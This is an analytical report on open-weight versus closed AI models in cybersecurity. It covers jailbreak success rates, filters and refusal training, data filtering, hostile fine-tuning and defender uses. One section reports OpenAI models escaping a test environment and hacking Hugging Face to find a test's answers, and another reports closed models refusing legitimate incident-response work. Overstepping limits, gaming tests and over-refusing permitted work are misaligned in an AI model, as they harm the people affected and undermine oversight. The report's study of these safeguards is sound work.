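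This sort of robustness protects the user from outsiders, while refusals are meant to stop the user from harming other people. A library could reasonably trust GLM-5.2 not to follow instructions in a stranger's email and still worry that the same model would readily help a thief who ran it. Reports that describe a model only as "secure" or "robust" often leave out which kind of protection they are describing.

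### Anthropic's test of GLM-5.3

Anthropic tested how easily an attacker could get past the safeguards GLM-5.3 had after Z.ai's two-week review. Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques defeated the safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

Even by the figure most favourable to Z.ai, the safeguards failed nearly two times in three. They might still deter a casual user, but they would probably slow a persistent attacker only a little. Fasano and colleagues conclude that Z.ai released the model "without meaningful safeguards". That fairly describes how the safeguards performed in these tests, although it could suggest that Z.ai had not tried.

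The difference between this result and CAISI's could come from the attacks or the tasks, so it doesn't show that Z.ai's safeguards got worse between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. CAISI used public jailbreaks on 30 requests, while Anthropic used its own selection of techniques in its own simulated scenarios.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and it both built the safeguards that withstood the attacks and chose the attacks. This could skew the results even if its staff didn't cheat, because people who design a defence tend to think of the attacks they have already prepared for, and an outsider might try others. The number of attempts also matters. If 30 attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 10%. After 300 failed attempts, the upper limit is about 1%.

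Anthropic evidently doesn't believe its safeguards are perfect, since it set up a programme for security researchers to report potential cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 and has asked for criticism of how it judges them. Other closed models have had serious failures. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

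The finding about GLM-5.3 is stronger than the comparison with Claude. It fits what government evaluators found with GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Because the weights are public, anyone with suitable hardware can also repeat the test on the same model. Outsiders can check the Claude result only through a service whose filters Anthropic may have changed since the test.

### How much is training and how much is filters?

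CAISI tested closed models with filters and open-weight models without them. This is a sensible way to find out what a member of the public can get from each model, but it doesn't fairly compare the developers' refusal training, because the filters gave the closed models an additional layer of protection.

CAISI's capability tests give an idea of how much the filters matter. With filters off but refusal training still in place, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview earned between 38% and 57% of the flags on ExploitBench. Refusal training evidently did not prevent these models, or GLM-5.2, from doing a lot of exploit development.

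On long technical tasks, closed models' safety advantage may come mostly from filters. This is an inference, because CAISI did not publish how often the closed models refused during the capability tests. It is plausible because all developers face the same dual-use problem in refusal training, but a company that hosts its model can also judge a request by the account's history.

The right comparison depends on what someone wants to know:

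| Question | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| What can people get without altering the model? | Public service, filters on | Weights as downloaded, no filters |
| Whose refusal training is better? | Filters off | Weights as downloaded, no filters |
| Whose hosted service is safer? | Public service, filters on | Developer's service, filters on |
| What can a determined attacker get? | Public service, filters on, under skilled attack | Weights that the attacker has altered |

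CAISI's safeguard tests address the question in the top row and also include public jailbreaks. They don't address the question in the bottom row, because CAISI didn't test any copies with the refusal training removed. CAISI therefore describes its results as a lower bound, meaning that people can misuse the model at least as easily as the tests suggest, and possibly much more easily.

The same limitation affects closed models less. An outsider who wants to misuse Opus 4.8 can usually do little except send it prompts, so a thorough prompt test covers most of the danger. An outsider with GLM-5.2's weights has other options that a prompt test doesn't cover, so the same score would be more misleading for GLM-5.2 than for Opus 4.8.

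### How refusals distort capability scores

Refusals also make ability harder to measure. If SaferAI had counted every task that Opus 4.7 refused as a failure, the model would have appeared very poor at hacking. UK AISI and CAISI avoided this problem by testing closed models with the filters switched off, but the resulting scores are for versions that most people can't use.

Suppose one model can solve 60% of tasks but refuses 70% of them. If it is equally likely to refuse easy and hard tasks, it solves 18 out of every 100. Another model can solve only 25% but never refuses, so it solves 25 out of 100. The first model has a much higher capability score, but an attacker without special access gets more from the second. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI made a similar point to TechCrunch, arguing that the most capable models are not necessarily the riskiest.

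These numbers are invented, and finding the true figures for any two real models would require testing them with filters on and off. But they show why the capability lag of several months doesn't measure how far behind criminals are. An open-weight model may become more useful to criminals than a closed one before it becomes as capable.

Some safeguards don't produce a refusal. If a safeguard had Opus 4.8 answer in place of Fable 5, an evaluator who only counts refusals would record that Fable 5 had complied and would miss the safeguard. Grading how useful the reply is, as CAISI tries to do with keywords, works better for these safeguards.

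### When a filter blocks the wrong people

All 30 of CAISI's requests are malicious, so a model that refused every request would get a perfect score, even though it would be useless. Safeguards can also err by refusing legitimate requests, and even a filter that seems accurate can do this surprisingly often.

Suppose a hosted model receives 10,000 requests about cybersecurity, 100 of them malicious. A filter catches 90% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 5% of the rest.

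| | Malicious | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Allowed | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Of the 585 requests that the filter blocks, 495 are legitimate. That is about 85% of the total, even though the filter is right about 95% of legitimate requests. The reason is that legitimate requests are so much more common. The general formula is:

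share of blocks that are mistakes = (wrongful block rate × legitimate requests) ÷ (wrongful block rate × legitimate requests + catch rate × malicious requests)

Cutting the wrongful block rate from 5% to 1% would reduce the mistaken blocks to 99 out of 189, or just over half. The share of blocks that are mistaken also depends on the mix of users. If 1,000 of the 10,000 requests were malicious, the original filter would block 900 of them and 450 legitimate ones, so only a third of its blocks would be mistaken. A filter that works well on a service with many criminal users could therefore frustrate users on one used mainly by security staff.

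Anthropic says Fable 5's classifiers are triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure includes correct blocks as well as mistaken ones and covers sessions on every subject, so it is not comparable to the 5% in this example. How often a user triggers a classifier may range from never, for a programmer who doesn't mention security, to several times a day, for someone who repairs vulnerabilities for a living.

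Over-refusal is a bigger problem in long tasks. If a filter wrongly blocks one message in 200 and a single block ends the job, a legitimate task of 300 messages has a 22% chance of finishing. With one wrongful block per 1,000 messages, the chance rises to 74%. These figures assume that each message is independent, but mistaken blocks probably cluster in certain jobs, so some defenders would never notice the filter and others would hardly finish anything. SaferAI's unfinished benchmark is an example of how this can affect users, and Hugging Face had a similar experience when closed models refused to help it investigate a break-in.

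Mistaken blocks and missed attacks do different amounts of harm, so comparing the 495 mistaken blocks with the 10 missed attacks isn't enough to judge the filter. A mistaken block might delay a defender by an hour, but a missed attack might lead to a theft. In the example, the filter stops 90 malicious requests and makes 495 mistaken blocks. It does more good than harm if the average malicious request would do more than 5.5 times (495 ÷ 90) as much damage as the average mistaken block.

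That assumes the 90 blocked requests come from people who then give up. If half of them get the same help from an open-weight model, the filter keeps only 45 harmful requests from being answered, and the threshold doubles to 11. As open-weight models improve, a strict filter on a closed model hinders defenders as much as before but probably prevents less harm.

### What a fair test would hold constant

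To compare developers' safeguards fairly, an evaluator would give every model the same requests, including legitimate ones. Some requests would state a malicious purpose, some a defensive purpose, and some no purpose. Each kind would include both short questions and long tasks, so that the evaluator could separate the effect of the stated purpose from the effect of length.

Comparisons should also use the same protections around each model. Testing each model with and without filters would show how much of its safety comes from training. For an open-weight model, the version with filters could be the developer's hosted service.

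To compare safeguards fairly, testers should have the same time and number of attempts for each model and be free to adapt their attacks to what they find. A fixed set of attacks gives an advantage to any developer that has already seen it. The testers should not work for any of the developers, and they should record dates and versions, because companies adjust the filters on hosted models.

Evaluators should then report both the share of malicious requests a safeguard misses and the share of legitimate requests it blocks. A developer can always catch more malicious requests by blocking more of everything, so the first rate means little without the second. Where evaluators can adjust the filters, they could set each one to block 1% of legitimate requests and then compare how many malicious requests get through. Refusal training can't be adjusted this way, so for a model without filters they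 would have to report the two rates side by side.

Such a test would have to be much larger than the published ones. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a filter that catches 90% of malicious requests from one that catches 80% takes about 200 malicious requests per model, and CAISI used 30. Distinguishing a filter that wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate requests from one that blocks 2% takes roughly 2,300 legitimate requests. These should be easier to collect than malicious requests because security staff produce them every day, although many companies would not want to share them.

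An evaluator could compare GLM-5.3 and Opus 4.8 fairly by putting the same filter in front of both, but the result would not apply to anyone who downloads GLM-5.3 and runs it without the filter.

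## Which safeguards last once the weights are public?

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data has held up better than any other protection a developer can build into a published model, but the best evidence comes from biology and medicine. The method will probably work less well against hacking, which draws on much the same knowledge as ordinary programming. Training a finished model to resist modification has worked only briefly in independent tests. Delays and hosting filters work only until people can run their own copies. Refusal training does not last either, because people who have the weights can often undo it easily, as AISI notes.

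### Leaving material out of the training data

A model gains most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first stage of training, which uses an enormous collection of text. Refusal training comes later and trains the model to withhold some of that knowledge, but does not remove it. With data filtering, the developer removes text on a dangerous subject before pretraining, so the model never learns that material. An outsider who wants the model to have that knowledge must add it through further training.

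In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how hard that is. The researchers, mostly from AISI and the research group EleutherAI, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. For the most heavily filtered model, they dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list of biological keywords, about 8% of the training data. The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on general tests but much worse on questions about biology relevant to weapons. On one version of the biology test, they did no better than chance.

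The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models (training them further on a smaller set of examples). The filtered models resisted this through 10,000 steps (small adjustments to the weights) on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Protections added after pretraining lasted less than a tenth as long.

Ten thousand steps is still not very many. The models were fine-tuned on about one token for every 1,800 in their original training data, and the run took some 17 hours on two data-centre chips. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can do this could train for longer at little extra cost. They think good data would be the bigger obstacle. The research dataset they used had cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble.

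Filtering also did not stop models from answering well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. A model that can search the web may therefore find what its developer filtered out.

Rathi and Radford (2026) report the largest published effect in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. On medical text, their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was only as good as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents was equivalent to cutting computing power by a factor of about 30. Both methods worked better on larger models, which is encouraging, although 1.8 billion parameters is tiny by current standards.

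Teaching the model medicine took 13 times as many tokens as reversing "unlearning", a method that tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. That is a real improvement, but a much smaller one than the factor of 7,000, which measures how little medicine the model knew to begin with rather than how hard it was to teach.

Filtering can also fail. OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of the training data for gpt-oss, the open-weight model it published in August 2025, and cut several biology collections by about half. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared gpt-oss with a similar OpenAI model trained without that cut and found no clear loss of biological knowledge, perhaps because a model can learn a subject from half of the documents on it.

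### Why hacking is harder to filter out than biology

Much dangerous biology consists of specific experimental findings, such as the conditions under which a procedure works. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by the US AI company Thinking Machines, suggests that models learn these findings from particular documents and can't easily work them out by reasoning. If so, a developer can remove those documents from the training data without much harm to the model's other abilities.

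Hacking depends much less on facts of this kind. A developer who wanted a model that couldn't notice the missing check in Shelfmark, which lets any reader open anyone's loan record, would have to remove text explaining that a program must check who is asking before it shows a record. But programmers need the same explanation to add the check. A model that had never read it would write more programs with this flaw, and it couldn't warn Shelfmark's maintainers about theirs.

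A model looking for flaws in a program can also read the program's code. This resembles the test in which O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models the relevant passage, and filtering offered no protection. The model can often run the program as well, and so learn from its own attempts what it did not learn from any document.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) treat this as an unsolved problem in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. They ask whether filtering can limit harmful abilities that are closely intertwined with useful ones, as offensive hacking is with defensive security.

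Evidence from real models is mixed on whether filtering security texts out of training data stops a model from learning to hack. When OpenAI gave gpt-oss extra training in hacking, the model barely improved. Wallace and colleagues found that most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and clumsy use of tools. If that is typical, hacking skill largely comes with general skill, and filtering would not prevent a model from gaining it for long. However, Z.ai raised GLM-5.3's cyber scores sharply with specialised training, and Moonshot AI lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's by removing cybersecurity data, so some of the skill does seem to depend on specific material.

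Moonshot AI's cut of less than ten points is the best published result for hacking, but it is far weaker than the results for biology. The company's test also can't show whether the effect would last, because it compared two versions before any outsider had trained the released one further. Z.ai's success with post-training suggests that a well-equipped team could restore a good part of what a filter had removed.

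### Training that resists later modification

Developers can also try to make dangerous material that a model has already learned hard to reach. Circuit breaking, for example, disrupts the model's internal processing of a forbidden subject. Other methods simulate tampering during training so that the model's protections are more likely to survive actual tampering.

The inventors of these defences often report that they withstand thousands of examples of hostile fine-tuning. The defences do much worse when other researchers test them. Casper and colleagues put the best result at several hundred steps, and Casper, in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk about the paper, put it at a couple of hundred at most. Defences that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) is also about how such defences erode as training continues.

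Users can even break safeguards like circuit breaking by accident. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned a model protected by circuit breaking on ordinary encyclopedia text, the protection soon stopped working. Models whose training data had been filtered to remove dangerous biology still lacked that knowledge after fine-tuning on the same text. A company that adapts a model to its own documents could therefore lose the protection from circuit breaking without noticing, but not the protection from filtering.

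Circuit breaking may still be worth adding to a filtered model, because it made models worse at using a supplied passage that contained the answer, which filtering could not do. The two methods together gave the best results overall, but they failed when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied such a passage.

*Gradient Immunity* (2026) proposes protecting a small, safety-critical part of a model's weights, for example by encrypting it, and leaving the rest open to change. The proposal assumes that attackers will not bypass or replace the protected part, because doing so would cost much more than ordinary fine-tuning. That may be true of a hobbyist, but a well-funded criminal group might be willing to pay.

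### Releasing a weaker version

A developer can also keep its most capable model private and publish a weaker one. Makers of biological models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences, have weakened their models by filtering the training data. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Evo 2's training data excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. The training data for ESM3-open excluded a large set of viral proteins.

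Filtering training data produces only the weaker model, so a developer who also wants a full version for trusted users must train twice. Some researchers are trying to avoid the second training run by gathering a chosen ability into a separate part of the model during pretraining. The developer could then publish the model without that part. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that this method has worked only at small scale.

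They also cite evidence that removing safeguards unlocks more dangerous capabilities in large models than in small ones. A small version therefore carries less hidden risk, as well as being less capable in normal use.

But a model that is weaker than one model can still match another. Even after Moonshot AI weakened it, Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5 in AISI's simulated attacks.

### Withholding or delaying the weights

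If a developer never publishes the weights, all its other safeguards stay in force, but the public loses the benefits of an open model. Thinking Machines suggests releasing a model in stages, giving access to defenders first, then opening a monitored service to the public, and publishing the weights only if the evidence supports it. A developer can also keep the weights private and let customers fine-tune the model on its servers, where it can watch for misuse and withdraw access. Thinking Machines sells such a service, so it has an interest in recommending one.

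Several developers have delayed releasing their weights. OpenAI postponed gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety testing, according to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported on 15 July that Thinking Machines was previewing Inkling-Small and would release the weights after testing. The company released them by the end of the month.

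Delaying release can give defenders time to use the model first. The benefit depends on how many flaws they find and, as with Shelfmark's small branch, on how many users install the fixes before the weights come out. The delay doesn't make the published model safer unless the developer changes it in the meantime.

Researchers have also looked for ways to publish only part of a model, such as keeping some layers on a private server so that nobody else can run the whole model alone. Casper and colleagues report that attackers can easily reconstruct a small private part of a small model, and that it is unclear how much harder this is with large models. A developer could instead publish an encrypted model that works only with its cooperation, but current methods can handle only tens of millions of parameters, while GLM-5.2 has 753 billion.

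### Filters run by hosting services

Most people who use a large open-weight model do not own the hardware to run it, so a host's filters can still apply to many of them. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) encourages companies to put filters around Inkling, the larger counterpart of Inkling-Small, because Inkling sometimes complies with harmful requests.

The card also includes scores from FORTRESS, a test that pairs harmful requests with harmless ones that resemble them. These scores give some idea of how much protection a hosted system can offer, and how often it refuses harmless requests as a result.

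| Model | Open or closed | Score on harmful requests | Score on harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | 96.0% | 55.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 82.4% | 98.1% |
| Inkling | Open-weight | 78.0% | 95.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | 71.3% | 90.0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Open-weight | 36.0% | 98.5% |

Higher is better in both columns. Fable 5 scored best on the harmful requests but seems to have refused nearly half of the harmless ones. Its classifiers may have caused some of these refusals, although the card does not separate their effect from that of training. Inkling came close to GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures, so an open-weight model can behave well as long as nobody alters it.

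These filters don't affect people who run the model themselves, as Forkast noted after Kimi K3's weights were released. Tse and colleagues still recommend filters because they prevent accidental misuse, deter unsophisticated users and give smaller companies something to build on.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Tests of the released version give only a lower bound on the danger, so the UK AI Security Institute recommends that auditors have full access to the model and measure what it can do after hostile fine-tuning.

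Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI tested how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the model if they could spend a million dollars or more on computing but could not build such a model from scratch. Wallace and colleagues trained private copies to comply with harmful requests, then made the copies as capable as they could in biology and hacking.

The researchers trained gpt-oss for hacking on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, then tested it on harder challenges and five simulated networks. Its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and OpenAI's closed model o3 scored higher. On the networks, every model scored zero unless it had hints. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve three-quarters of the professional-level ones. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code on a private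 machine, but doing so against a live system would probably attract attention.

The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI assessed the model before release and concluded that an attacker could not bring it up to "High" capability, the company's term for abilities that significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. OpenAI also concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology.

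In biology, the researchers compared gpt-oss with o3 and with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3. In hacking, they compared it only with o3, which was below the High level. OpenAI's conclusion about hacking therefore rested mainly on how capable gpt-oss was, while its conclusion about biology also took account of marginal risk, the danger a release adds beyond that of models already available.

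Marginal risk depends on what is already public. A model that would add a good deal of risk in January may add almost none in June if another developer publishes a similar one in March. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel call this standard "a moving target". It also means that a release by the least careful developer can make similar releases by everyone else easier to justify.

Small increases can add up, too. If each of ten releases scores three points higher than the best model before it, the last scores 30 points above the starting level, even though no single increase looks large. Wallace and colleagues gave a similar warning and advised developers to consider a model's absolute risk as well.

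### Have later developers run the same test?

Few developers of open-weight models have reported testing deliberately modified versions of them. Özcan and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable evaluations. Casper and colleagues examined the documents for ten widely downloaded language models released in 2025, each from a different organisation. As of mid-October that year, only the documents for gpt-oss reported tests of deliberately modified versions.

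In July 2026, Thinking Machines followed OpenAI's example by fine-tuning versions of Inkling and Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests, then testing them on biology and hacking. The fine-tuned versions did no better than existing open-weight models, and the company concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk. OpenAI's hacking test was more demanding because OpenAI also trained gpt-oss to become better at hacking.

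The company's reasoning shows how much the standard had changed in a year. It noted that defenders already had to deal with downloadable models at least as capable as Inkling. One was GLM-5.2, released a month earlier.

Z.ai now supports worst-case testing in principle. In a framework that Z.ai developed with Concordia AI, Tse and colleagues call it necessary to test a model under hostile fine-tuning before an open-weight release. They present the staged release of GLM-5.3 as an example of careful practice but give no worst-case test results for it.

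### Sixteen open problems

The survey of ten models is part of a wider review by Casper and colleagues, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in March 2026. The review sets out 16 unsolved technical problems in five groups. The last column of this table shows how many of the ten models had documents that mentioned each kind of safety work.

| Area | Problems | One unanswered question | Models out of ten |
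|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing training data | 3 | Does filtering work for skills that are also useful? | 6 |
| Training against modification | 3 | Can a defence last without making the model worse? | 0 |
| Testing modified models | 4 | Which modifications should a worst-case test include? | 1 |
| Releasing in stages | 3 | Can outsiders reconstruct a part that stays private? | 0 |
| Tracing published models | 3 | Can an identifying mark survive changes to the weights? | 0 |

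A developer may have done work that its documents don't mention, so the zeros do not prove neglect. The count of six in the top row may also overstate how many developers used a lasting safeguard, because some of them described choosing data for later stages of training, while the durable results come from filtering data before pretraining.

Casper and colleagues think companies have little incentive to improve their safeguards, because the research is expensive and no safeguard will resist unlimited effort. They want developers to publish their safeguard methods and test results with the weights, so that others can build on them.

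### What a defeatable safeguard is worth

Enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard in the weights. Casper and colleagues accept this and argue that the practical aim is to make removing safeguards burdensome. Even a modest burden may stop many people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, though it identifies highly motivated criminals as a concern.

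Safeguards only have to be removed once per model. Tse and colleagues point out that a professional team can alter a model and share the result, which people without those skills can then run.

This weakens the case for refusal training but does not eliminate it. Suppose 1,000 people would misuse a model if it readily helped them, and 900 of them could not alter it themselves. If half of the 900 obtain an altered copy, the refusals still stop the other 450. These numbers are invented, but obtaining and running a copy both take some effort. Inkling, for example, needs at least 600 gigabytes of memory on data-centre chips even when compressed.

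Data filtering is a more durable safeguard because someone has to collect expert material, pay for the training and get it right before there is an altered copy to share. This could delay misuse for a long time in biology, but probably for much less time in hacking, where the records of thousands of old flaws and their repairs are already public.

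## What do defenders gain from open-weight models?

In July 2026 the model-sharing company Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in, after safeguards on leading closed models blocked the work. Open-weight models help defenders most in cases like this, where the material looks like an attack or has to stay in-house. They also make repeated scanning cheap, and no supplier can switch off a downloaded copy. Defenders who can get the best closed models are still better off using those to search major software for flaws. Repairs are slow with either kind of model. Anthropic knows of fixes for only about one in eight of the flaws it has reported to maintainers.

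### The Hugging Face break-in

The first public account was Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July. An AI agent system had broken into part of the company's infrastructure and carried out the whole attack itself, reaching some internal datasets and several credentials (passwords and access keys). Hugging Face found no sign that it had altered any public models or datasets.

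At that point Hugging Face did not know which model was responsible. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, had carried out the intrusion. OpenAI had been measuring their hacking ability on ExploitGym, with reduced refusals and without the filters that apply to customers. The models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. Fortune (2026), covering Hugging Face's report from later that month, called the intrusion the first significant autonomous AI hack.

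Hugging Face's staff had to analyze a log of more than 17,000 actions to find out what the intruder had done. They first tried leading closed models, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies as Claude Opus and Fable. The log contained real attack commands and exploit code, and the models' safeguards blocked the requests. According to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), the blocked tasks were malware analysis and incident response, which meant working out what the hostile code did and what the intruder had touched. Hugging Face concluded that the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

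The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own servers. It helped them reconstruct the order of events, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. It also extracted traces that would help them recognise the same intruder elsewhere. Hugging Face estimates that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

GLM-5.2 may have contributed less than some accounts suggest. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* credits it with both analysing and containing the intrusion, but Hugging Face credits it only with the analysis. An AI-assisted monitoring system had already flagged the intrusion, and Hugging Face does not name the model that system used. GLM-5.2's advantage was that it did analyse the log, and there is no evidence that it did so better than Claude would have.

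Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised defenders to prepare before an attack by vetting a capable model that they can run themselves.

Trusted access might also have prevented the problem if Hugging Face had already had it, but OpenAI admitted the company to its programme only after the break-in. A company that applies during an attack may have to wait for approval while the intruder is still inside its systems. Even with approval, it would have to send its logs, and any credentials in them, to another company.

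### What people gain by running the model themselves

Many defenders have material as sensitive as Hugging Face's log. A list of Shelfmark's unrepaired flaws, for example, would be as useful to a thief as to the maintainers. When Z.ai still offered GLM-5.3 only as a hosted service, noze's *GLM-5.3* pointed out that the model could not be used on code that had to stay on the premises. Renting an open-weight model from a hosting company has the same drawback, because the host receives the data.

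Open-weight models also cost less. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* cites an estimate by Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, that GLM-5.2 could program about as well as Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 for as little as a quarter of the cost. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that Graphistry, which makes software for security investigations, called GLM-5.2 the first open-weight model it had tested that it would recommend for work close to the level of leading closed models.

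A team could spend the savings on more scans, but repeated scans of the same code bring diminishing returns. If every scan had the same independent chance *p* of finding each flaw, the share found after *n* scans would be:

share found = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

In Semgrep's test of repeated scanning, GLM-5.2 found about 14% of the 27 flaws per scan. If the scans had been independent, five of them should have found 53% of the flaws, or about 14. They found about six, because the model kept missing many of the same flaws. Scanning again whenever the code changes would probably be more useful than rescanning the same code, since new code may bring new flaws.

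Defenders can also train an open-weight model further for a particular job. Foundation-Sec-8B, for instance, is a version of Meta's Llama that its developers trained on additional security text. A company could do the same with its own incident reports without sharing them outside the company.

A security team with its own copy of a model also avoids interruptions like the shutdown of Fable 5 in June, which would have forced any team that depended on it to use other tools for 19 days. But the team can't count on getting a newer version, since Chinese officials have considered limiting foreign access to China's leading models.

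### OpenVuln and Z.ai's free scans

When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August, it also released OpenVuln, a service that uses the model to scan code for vulnerabilities, according to WIRED. Axios reported that the scans are free for open-source maintainers. Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai would also audit selected open-source projects and provide model access for defensive work through another programme, Open Source Shield.

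Z.ai's disclosure ledger is the closest thing to a published result, but it can't show how well OpenVuln works, because specialists had gathered the findings before the service launched. There is some evidence that the flaws are real, since the six most recent entries on the ledger's front page all have CVE numbers, which identify flaws in an international public catalogue. These six affect software such as Linux, FreeBSD and Apple's Safari browser, and the Linux flaw had been in the code for 11 years.

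A CVE number doesn't prove that anyone has repaired the flaw. Of the 2,436 flaws in the ledger, 55% are rated medium (1,286) or low (53) in severity.

### What Project Glasswing found and how much of it maintainers fixed

In the first month of Project Glasswing, the partner organisations with access to Mythos Preview reported more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in software they maintain or depend on, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. The internet company Cloudflare found about 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical.

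Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself and estimated that they contained another 6,202 high or critical flaws. Independent security firms checked 1,752 of the findings and judged 90.6% valid, but confirmed only 62.4% as high or critical. If the model had rated all 1,752 as high or critical, it overstated the severity of more than a quarter of them.

Anthropic's public dashboard covers only open-source software, so it doesn't show how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners have fixed. According to an early Anthropic update quoted on the blog skybrian, open-source projects had 75 patches for 530 high or critical flaws. Patches took two weeks on average, but that figure probably covers mostly the easier repairs, because the slower ones were still unfinished.

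The next table compares Anthropic's count in May, as Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, recorded it, with Anthropic's count in November.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Share with a patch | 6.1% | 12.4% |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, but the number without one grew from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. Over those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that rate, they would need almost four years to patch the rest, even if Anthropic reported nothing new. The true backlog is probably smaller, because some reports are false alarms and Anthropic may not know of every patch. The counts on the two dates are also not perfectly comparable, because Anthropic removed many duplicates before the November count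 (*About this dashboard*, 2026).

Maintainers had replied to 3,635 of the reports by November, so at least 3,000 had a reply but no known patch. Much of the delay therefore comes after a maintainer has seen the report.

The release of GLM-5.3's weights in August took away much of the head start that Anthropic had meant to give defenders. Two months later, most of the flaws Anthropic had reported still had no known patch.

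Baptista and Chen describe the organisations with access to Mythos as a consortium of Western companies. Other organisations could still benefit from patches to shared open-source software. But a hospital in Brazil that wrote its own booking system, for instance, could have used Mythos Preview to check it only if Anthropic had selected the hospital.

### How closed developers have widened access

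Anthropic has since made its strongest models' findings more widely available. In August, it began using Mythos 5 to scan code for business customers of its Claude Security product and adding the model to partners' defensive tools. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) reports that users receive the results but cannot use the model directly. Anthropic also promised $35 million in credits for open-source security work.

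In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) introduced OSS Scanner, which gives participating projects free, regular scans by the company's strongest models. To qualify, a project must usually be well established and important to infrastructure or users' security, according to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026). The service is meant for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, which excludes many of the volunteers who need the most help.

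In OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme, selected researchers use a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to look for flaws. Techzine reports that they work with the security company Trail of Bits and overworked maintainers of critical open-source projects.

| Option | Who can use it | What they get | Who receives the code or logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model on private servers | Anyone with the hardware | The model itself | Only the user |
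| Mythos 5 in Claude Security | Business customers | Scan results | Anthropic |
| OSS Scanner | Established, important open-source projects | Scan reports | The code is already public |
| OpenAI's trusted access | Defenders OpenAI approves | A less restricted hosted model | OpenAI |

### Do small teams and other countries depend on open models?

NVIDIA argues that companies and countries need advanced defensive AI that they can inspect, adapt and run themselves. In July it announced the Open Secure AI Alliance, which aims to provide such tools. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". Both companies stand to gain from wider use of open-weight models, since NVIDIA sells chips that run them and Hugging Face distributes the weights.

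The argument is weakest for maintainers of well-known open-source software, who can now get free scans from developers of closed models. Small teams that don't qualify for these scans can still use an ordinary closed model to look for flaws, although its safeguards may stop them from proving that a flaw is exploitable.

Open models are harder to replace when a team has confidential code or needs to investigate an attack. But few small companies have servers that can run a model as large as GLM-5.2. A smaller model on a laptop, like the one SRLabs tested, may be more realistic for them.

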